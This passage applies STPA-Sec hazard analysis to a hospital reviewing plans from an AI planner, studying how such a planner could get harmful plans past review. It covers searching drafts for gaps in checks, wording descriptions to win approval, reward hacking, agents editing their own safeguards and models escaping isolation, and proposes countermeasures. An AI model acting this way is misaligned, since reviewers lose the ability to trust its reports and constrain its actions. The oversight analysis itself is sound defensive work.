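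Their constraints include both kinds of protection. One forbids the controller from starting the pump if it has received no information about the water level. If a hacker sent a false level, the controller could start the pump without breaking that rule. Another constraint requires a limit that keeps the water from reaching a dangerous level, but leaves open how to enforce it. A float that mechanically closes a valve would work even if the controller were compromised. A maximum written into the controller's software would not help if the hacker could change the software or the reading it uses.

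Leveson claims that STPA's coverage and cost advantages over older methods also hold for security, but she gives no figures. The ship study neither confirms nor refutes this claim, since it applied STPA-Sec to one command and did not measure cost.

### What later versions add

Several researchers have found that STPA-Sec handles secrets poorly. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports two such reviews. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found that STPA-Sec gave too little guidance on deliberate causes, left out data exchanges that weren't directly part of controlling the process, and could not cover confidentiality. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found that it could miss essential security problems, and recommended combining it with threat models based on data flow.

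The hospital's first step covers confidentiality because it lists disclosure as a loss. The gap is in the control structure, which shows only commands and feedback. Suppose the old system sends a copy of every prescription to a research database each night. The copy controls nothing and gives no feedback to any controller, so the staff could leave it out of the control structure without breaking any of STPA's rules. An intruder could then steal the records from the research database. A separate map of where the records go would include that database.

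Another extension, STPA-SafeSec (Friedberg and colleagues, 2017), combines the safety and security analyses and maps each abstract control loop onto the devices and networks that implement it. The hospital's control structure shows the command to switch the terminals as a single arrow. In the building, that command might cross the same network equipment as the visitors' wireless internet, which would give an intruder a way to reach it. *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses the method to study cyber-attacks on nuclear plants, with a test installation of the water system that returns condensed steam.

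*SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis with an explicit model of the adversary. It separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. For example, a late message affects the receiver the same way whether the network was busy or somebody delayed it. This keeps the useful part of the argument that intent doesn't matter, but analysts must still state in the adversary model what an attacker can do. They must also write down assumptions that other analyses leave implicit. The hospital would need to do this before deciding which assumptions belong in K_fixed.

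*A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security*, a University of Southampton thesis, changes the theory as well as the method. It bases its method, SE-STPA, on a model of both accidents and attacks, and develops the method through two case studies.

### Attackers inside the control structure

Recent studies of AI have used ordinary STPA even when they considered deliberate harm. One of the hazards in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is a tampered description that steers an AI tool's hazard analysis. For example, an intruder at the hospital could delete the dispensing cabinet from the description that the staff give their AI analyst, and the analyst would have no reason to write a constraint for the cabinet. To guard against this, the staff could keep a printed copy of the description they approved and compare it with the one the tool used.

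*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* considers a harder case, in which an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness might steal code from the company that uses it. Here the possible attacker is part of the control structure.

STPA-Sec covers insiders in principle, because closing off a vulnerable state protects against anyone who might exploit it. But its constraints are often instructions to a controller, such as "the executing software shall not switch the terminals when reconciliation is incomplete". If the executing software is itself the attacker, it can ignore the instruction and falsely report that it complied. The hospital therefore needs a second controller that can block the command and that gets its information from a different source. Each controller that might be hostile removes more assumptions from K_fixed. If the planner is hostile, the attacker is also writing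 the plan under review.

STPA-Sec also works best when defenders can revise their constraints faster than attackers can defeat them. After an accident, the hospital can fix the cause, and the next accident won't be designed to get around the fix. An attacker may start looking for another gap immediately. Suppose he needs a days to find one after each fix, and the hospital needs r days to notice and close it. If he finds only one gap at a time, the share of time during which the hospital is exposed is:

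r / (a + r)

If the hospital takes 14 days, it is exposed about 13 per cent of the time when the attacker takes 90 days and 93 per cent when the attacker takes one.

Revision can be especially slow in industrial systems. Nourian and Madnick note that installing a security update may mean taking a plant offline, which is expensive and often impossible. They also cite a nuclear plant that shut down by accident after a software update. Attackers can also do much of their searching out of sight. Nourian and Madnick think Stuxnet's makers probably tested it first on a similar plant, where the Iranian operators couldn't learn from any failed attempts.

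## Planners that search for gaps in the constraints

The hospital will run any plan that passes the reviewer's checks, so an AI planner doesn't have to break in, unlike Stuxnet's makers, who had to find a gap in the plant's defences and get their program through it. If the planner drafts many plans and submits the one it rates highest, that plan may pass only because the checks have a gap.

### Faults, opponents and search

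A faulty disk damages records regardless of which ones the hospital checks, so a comparison program that covers 99 per cent of the records can detect about 99 per cent of the damage. But a planner that tests its drafts against the same program will discard every draft the program would catch, so any damage from the remaining drafts will be in the 1 per cent of records that the program doesn't cover.

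Older hazard analysis methods suit the faulty disk better. According to *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), safety engineers traditionally assumed that users make honest mistakes but don't try to disrupt the system, so keeping a system safe took less continuous effort than keeping it secure. Barrett and colleagues add that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems that don't learn, adapt or develop new abilities.

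FRAM, which Carlucci and colleagues used to study how working controls weaken, has a similar limit. They write that it assumes variation comes from people and systems doing their best, "not from deliberate optimisation against the controls". An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. All four of their patterns could occur without such an agent, but the patterns don't show how much worse things could get if an agent searched for weak points. STPA-Sec allows for deliberate causes, but its usual attacker doesn't write the plan under review.

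*Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of coded messages that computers use to identify each other or authorise payments. Most engineers program what the paper calls Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by chance, but a protocol designer programs Satan's computer, a network under an opponent's control, whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

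They give the example of a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its main computers were busy. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. He didn't need to break the encryption, because nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A scratched strip would hardly ever turn one customer's number into another's, so years of accidental damage might never have exposed the flaw.

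An AI planner can fall between Murphy and Satan, since it may search thoroughly without intending harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The example sets separate limits for harm from mistakes and harm from an AI's scheming, each at 1 in 40,000, and leaves the argument about mistakes to another safety case. The separation makes sense because a planner's record of honest mistakes is poor evidence of what a scheming planner could do. But a planner that only looks for the fastest plan is hard to put in either category, because it isn't scheming, yet the risk can grow the longer it searches.

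### The selection effect

Let e be the fraction of harmful plans among all the plans that pass the checks. If the hospital ran one passing plan chosen at random, the probability of harm would be e. Now suppose the planner generates n passing plans independently and prefers harmful ones. Each plan is harmless with probability 1 − e, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The probability that the planner finds at least one harmful plan to submit is therefore:

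P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If one passing plan in 10,000 is harmful, e = 0.0001, and the probability grows as follows:

| Passing plans generated (n) | Probability of finding a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The reviewer sees one plan and can't tell from reading it whether it was the planner's only draft or was selected from 100,000.

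Better checks help, but more searching can cancel the improvement. With e = 0.0001, the planner has an even chance of finding a harmful plan after about 6,900 drafts. If the hospital makes e ten times smaller, the planner needs about 69,000 drafts for the same chance. With ten times the computing power, it can produce that many in the same time.

The hospital also cannot easily show by testing that e is small enough. To keep P below 1 per cent against a planner that generates 100,000 plans, e would have to be about one in ten million. To be 95 per cent confident that it is, the staff would have to examine about 30 million randomly chosen passing plans and find them all harmless. An argument that no passing plan can be harmful would be much more useful, because if e is zero, P is zero however long the planner searches.

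The formula also assumes that drafts are independent, but a planner's drafts often resemble one another. If 10,000 drafts were small variations on 20 designs, the search might be closer to n = 20, for which P is only 0.2 per cent. The formula can also underestimate P, because a planner that learns from each draft how to improve the next may find a harmful plan much sooner than one that generates drafts at random. The planner also has to prefer the harmful plans, either because it recognises them or because they score well on whatever it is trying to maximise.

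The hospital could weaken that preference by having a separate program pick one passing plan at random. This would bring the probability of harm back to e, but the chosen plan would usually be slower or more expensive than the best one. Random selection would also fail if the planner had already filled the batch with plans it ranked highly.

Another option is to stop the planner from testing drafts privately by keeping the checking program on a machine it can't use and limiting how many plans it may submit. The tests of Soteria allowed at most eight retries, far fewer than 10,000 drafts. But a planner that can't test its drafts will submit more plans that fail, and the reviewer will spend longer returning them.

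### Harm without malice

A planner can favour harmful plans because of the goal the hospital gave it. Suppose the hospital wants the migration finished as quickly as possible. A plan that leaves the pharmacy's dispensing cabinet connected to the old system takes less time than one that moves it to the new system. Nobody wrote a constraint about the cabinet, so both plans pass. The planner submits the faster one, even though it leaves the cabinet reading outdated prescriptions.

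If every harmful plan were faster than every harmless one, a planner that selects only for speed would choose a harmful plan as often as one that selects for harm to patients, and the same formula would apply. If speed were unrelated to harm, the planner would choose a harmful plan with probability e, no matter how many drafts it compared.

Most real cases probably fall between these two. Suppose all the harmful plans are among the fastest 1 per cent, but are no faster than the other plans in that group. With e = 0.0001, harmful plans make up 1 per cent of the fast group. A planner that generates 1,000 plans and submits the fastest will almost certainly choose from that group, so the probability of harm is about 1 per cent. That is a hundred times e, but generating more plans won't raise it. The hospital needs to know what its objective rewards, as well as how many harmful plans its checks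 let through. It could ask for the fastest plan that includes a test of every connected device, but the staff would first have to think of devices.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve a security test. The assumption that the models were isolated failed even though they had no evident wish to do harm.

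OpenAI uses the term "reward hacking" for completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get. It gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because the designers had rewarded something other than what they wanted.

So far e has been a fixed property of the checks. A planner can increase it, because the checks depend on the reviewer's information, her assumptions about the hospital, the plans she has already approved and the controls around the software.

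### When the planner describes its own plan

Much of the reviewer's process model comes from the planner's description of what each step does. An honest description can mislead her by accident. A planner that searches for approval can also mislead her by comparing many descriptions and submitting the one most likely to persuade her, even if every sentence in it is true.

For example, the plan may accurately state that the new system will have "the same permissions as the old system". If the old system still lets former employees in, the new one will too. But the wording sounds careful, so the reviewer may record the permissions in her table as set correctly and wrongly approve the plan. She would have rejected it if it had said, just as accurately, that "former employees will keep their access".

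A planner that supplies all of the reviewer's facts can influence her decision by choosing which ones to include. Barrett and colleagues mention "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control the people who are supposed to control it. This could happen in plan review even if the planner obeyed every command.

The best response is to get feedback from sources that don't depend on the planner. The hospital can name such a source for each variable in the switch-over table. Nurses can confirm that their charts are ready, and the IT department can list the accounts that can open the new system. The comparison program can come from a different supplier and run under an account that the planner can't use.

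The feedback also has to identify what it refers to. Anderson and Needham describe a login protocol in which a server translated a coded reply for another computer without naming the user whose reply it was. An opponent who tried to log in at about the same time as a real user could swap the two answers and pass as that user. Anderson and Needham recommend that a message name the people involved whenever its meaning depends on who they are. The hospital's comparison program should likewise report which two copies it compared and when, not just "match". Otherwise someone could mistake a result from Friday's trial for Sunday's.

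Independent feedback takes work. If a nurse on each of twelve wards spends ten minutes confirming the charts, checking one variable takes two hours of staff time per plan. That is reasonable for a weekend migration but not for dozens of plans a day. The hospital also has to make sure the sources are separate. A comparison program that the planner configured, or that reads the same log as the planner, provides little independent feedback.

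Even perfect feedback covers only the present state of the variables someone chose to measure, so a sensor reading on Friday can't show what step 9 will do on Sunday. The reviewer still needs someone who understands the step and isn't the planner.

### When a plan changes the controls

The reviewer's control structure describes the hospital before the plan runs, but a migration changes the accounts, permissions, logs and network connections that make up the hospital's controls.

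Suppose the plan combines several administrator accounts into one to make the new system easier to manage. The executing software needs the combined account to copy the records, but it can also use that account to edit the rules of the monitor that is supposed to restrain it. The charts, the backup, the comparison and the lock may all still be in the right state, so the switch-over table gives no warning.

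The same problem arises at AI companies. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and may try to modify them. Barrett and colleagues list AI systems that modify their own training or architecture among the cases their analysis hasn't fully addressed.

The hospital can respond by enforcing some constraints through things that no step in the plan can change. To protect the last good copy of the records, it can keep that copy on an unplugged disk. To make sure "halt" always works, it can install a switch in the server room that cuts the executing software's connection to the database. A planner can't reconfigure either one by sending commands.

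The reviewer can also protect an approved plan with a digital signature, a code calculated from the plan's exact text that only someone with her secret key can produce. A separate machine in front of the database then refuses any command that doesn't belong to a signed plan. If anyone changes a step after she approves it, the signature no longer matches. Neither the planner nor the executing software should have an account on that machine or access to her key.

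A signature protects only what it covers. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity system in which customers bought tokens for their meters. The designers protected the value stored in each token but not the tariff code, so people could make tokens that priced electricity at a fraction of a cent per unit and kept a meter running almost forever. Similarly, if the reviewer signs the twelve steps but not the settings file those steps read, somebody could change what the steps do without changing the signed text.

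She can also sign something she doesn't understand. Anderson and Needham warn that when a signature is attached to encrypted data, nobody can assume the signer knows what the data contain. A step like "install the supplier's latest update" poses a similar problem, because she would be approving whatever the update turned out to be. The signed plan should include the exact version of everything it runs.

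Her approval should also state where and when it applies. In 1982 Denning and Sacco proposed a protocol in which Alice signed a temporary key and sent it to Bob. The signed part didn't name Bob, so he could pass it on to somebody else and pretend to be Alice until her timestamp expired, a flaw nobody noticed for twelve years. Similarly, a hospital approval that named no system and no date could be used to authorise the same steps on another database a month later.

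These protections make the migration less flexible. If someone finds a typing error in a command at 2 a.m. on Sunday, the reviewer has to get up and sign a corrected plan. An unplugged disk also can't receive Saturday's prescriptions, so the protected copy is slightly out of date. The larger limitation is that a switch or a key can't enforce many of the hospital's constraints. A disk in a safe helps satisfy SC-3, and encryption can support SC-2 by keeping out people without the key, but neither can ensure that the dose on a nurse's screen is correct, as SC-1 requires.

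### When approved plans combine

In March the reviewer approves a plan that gives a research team access to a reporting server, which holds no patient data. In May she approves another plan that copies the medication records to that server every night so that managers get their reports sooner. Each plan looks acceptable on its own, but together they let researchers read every patient's prescriptions, which violates SC-2.

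Two planners could produce this combination by accident. A single planner that wrote both plans could also choose the second with the first in mind. It might do so just because the researchers had asked for more data and the combination met their request without raising an objection.

Anderson and Needham compare a similar attack to a trick for playing postal chess against two grandmasters. The player takes white in one game and black in the other, then relays each grandmaster's moves to the other, so he can't lose both games even if he knows little chess.

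Needham himself had helped design a protocol in 1978 that was vulnerable to the same attack. Alice starts a genuine exchange with Charlie, who passes her messages to Bob and convinces Bob that he is talking to Alice. The exchange looks normal to both Alice and Bob. The protocol had only three messages, but nobody pointed out the flaw for seventeen years.

Whether the protocol was wrong depends on what its designers assumed. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that the intruder in the 1978 paper could read, alter and replay messages but was not a registered user of the network. That intruder couldn't carry out the attack, because it requires Alice to start a conversation with Charlie. The protocol achieved its original aim but fails when the opponent is a legitimate user. The hospital's planner is a legitimate user, so the reviewer can't rely on safeguards designed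 only to keep strangers out.

She can check the constraints against the state the hospital would be in if the new plan were added to everything already approved. For SC-2, she would list everyone able to read the records after May's plan, whichever plan had given them access, and the list would include the researchers. Comparing each new plan with every possible group of old ones isn't practical, because a hundred approved plans form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

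Software can do some of this. The published safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues studied include automated tests that flag changes to a company's code that would break a security-related property. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors track the number and age of exceptions to permissions. A hospital could do the same and ask why a temporary exception from March still exists in October.

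To review cumulative effects, the hospital has to keep an accurate, current record of its systems. It also has to approve plans one at a time or make sure that plans approved together can't affect each other. Otherwise, two reviewers could each approve a plan without knowing about the other's. If each review takes half an hour, one reviewer can approve at most 16 plans in an eight-hour day.

A record of the current state also leaves out what people have already learned. Suppose one plan lets a contractor see a list of patients and their room numbers for a day. A month later, another lets the same contractor see doses by room. Neither permission would look serious by itself, and the first has expired, but a contractor who kept the list could match doses to patients. The hospital therefore has to record what it has disclosed as well as who has access now. It still won't see plans approved elsewhere,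 such as one the same planner wrote for the company that runs the hospital's servers.

### When the planner knows more than the assumptions

The reviewer bases her domain assumptions, K, on what the hospital's staff know. A capable planner may have read every manual for the database, including descriptions of effects that the staff have never seen.

The hospital assumes that only the staff's additions change the new records between the comparison and the switch-over. Suppose the new database runs a clean-up at 4 a.m. every Sunday that shortens long dosage instructions without logging it. The comparison program finishes at 3:30 and reports a match, and the terminals switch at 5:15. The plan passes every check, but nurses see instructions with the last few words missing.

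The comparison program worked correctly in this example, and the check was reasonable given what the staff knew. But the planner may have information about the clean-up when the reviewer has none. An honest planner might mention the clean-up, but one that the hospital rewards only for getting plans approved has little incentive to.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) contrasts security with other engineering, where engineers normally guarantee that a system will work as long as its environment satisfies certain assumptions. In security, the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". A planner can invalidate them without tampering with anything, because the order and timing it chooses for its steps determine the conditions under which each assumption has to hold.

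The reviewer can reject any plan that goes beyond what the hospital understands. The staff would list the actions whose effects they have tested and the conditions of each test. She would send back a plan that used any other action, or a listed action under other conditions, without having to show that the plan was dangerous. If nobody had tested a migration on a Sunday morning, she could ask for a trial on a copy at the same hour, which would probably reveal the shortened instructions.

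This reply makes a capable planner less useful. The planner could still find a better order for familiar steps, but the reviewer would reject a new technique even if it was safer than the old one. The reviewer would also reject every plan for a chemical synthesis that no laboratory had tried. Testing also takes a lot of work. If the hospital listed 40 actions and tested each under five conditions, it would need to run 200 trials before it could approve the first plan.

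Writing the assumptions down helps even if nobody can test them all. Anderson and Needham found that when people used formal logic to examine a protocol, most of the work was in stating the protocol precisely, and after that any bug was usually obvious. They conclude that designers should state their assumptions and goals explicitly, including any properties of the underlying algorithms that an attacker could use. For the hospital, this means asking the database's supplier what the software does automatically and adding the answers to K.

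Familiar actions can still have unexpected results when a planner combines them in a new order. The protocols with flaws that lasted twelve and seventeen years had only a few messages each, and their designers had published them for other experts to examine. Anderson and Needham observe that a designer can always check for known mistakes, but that someone occasionally comes up with a new one. The hospital may have tested "copy", "lock" and "switch" separately and know exactly what each does, but never have run them in the order the planner chose.
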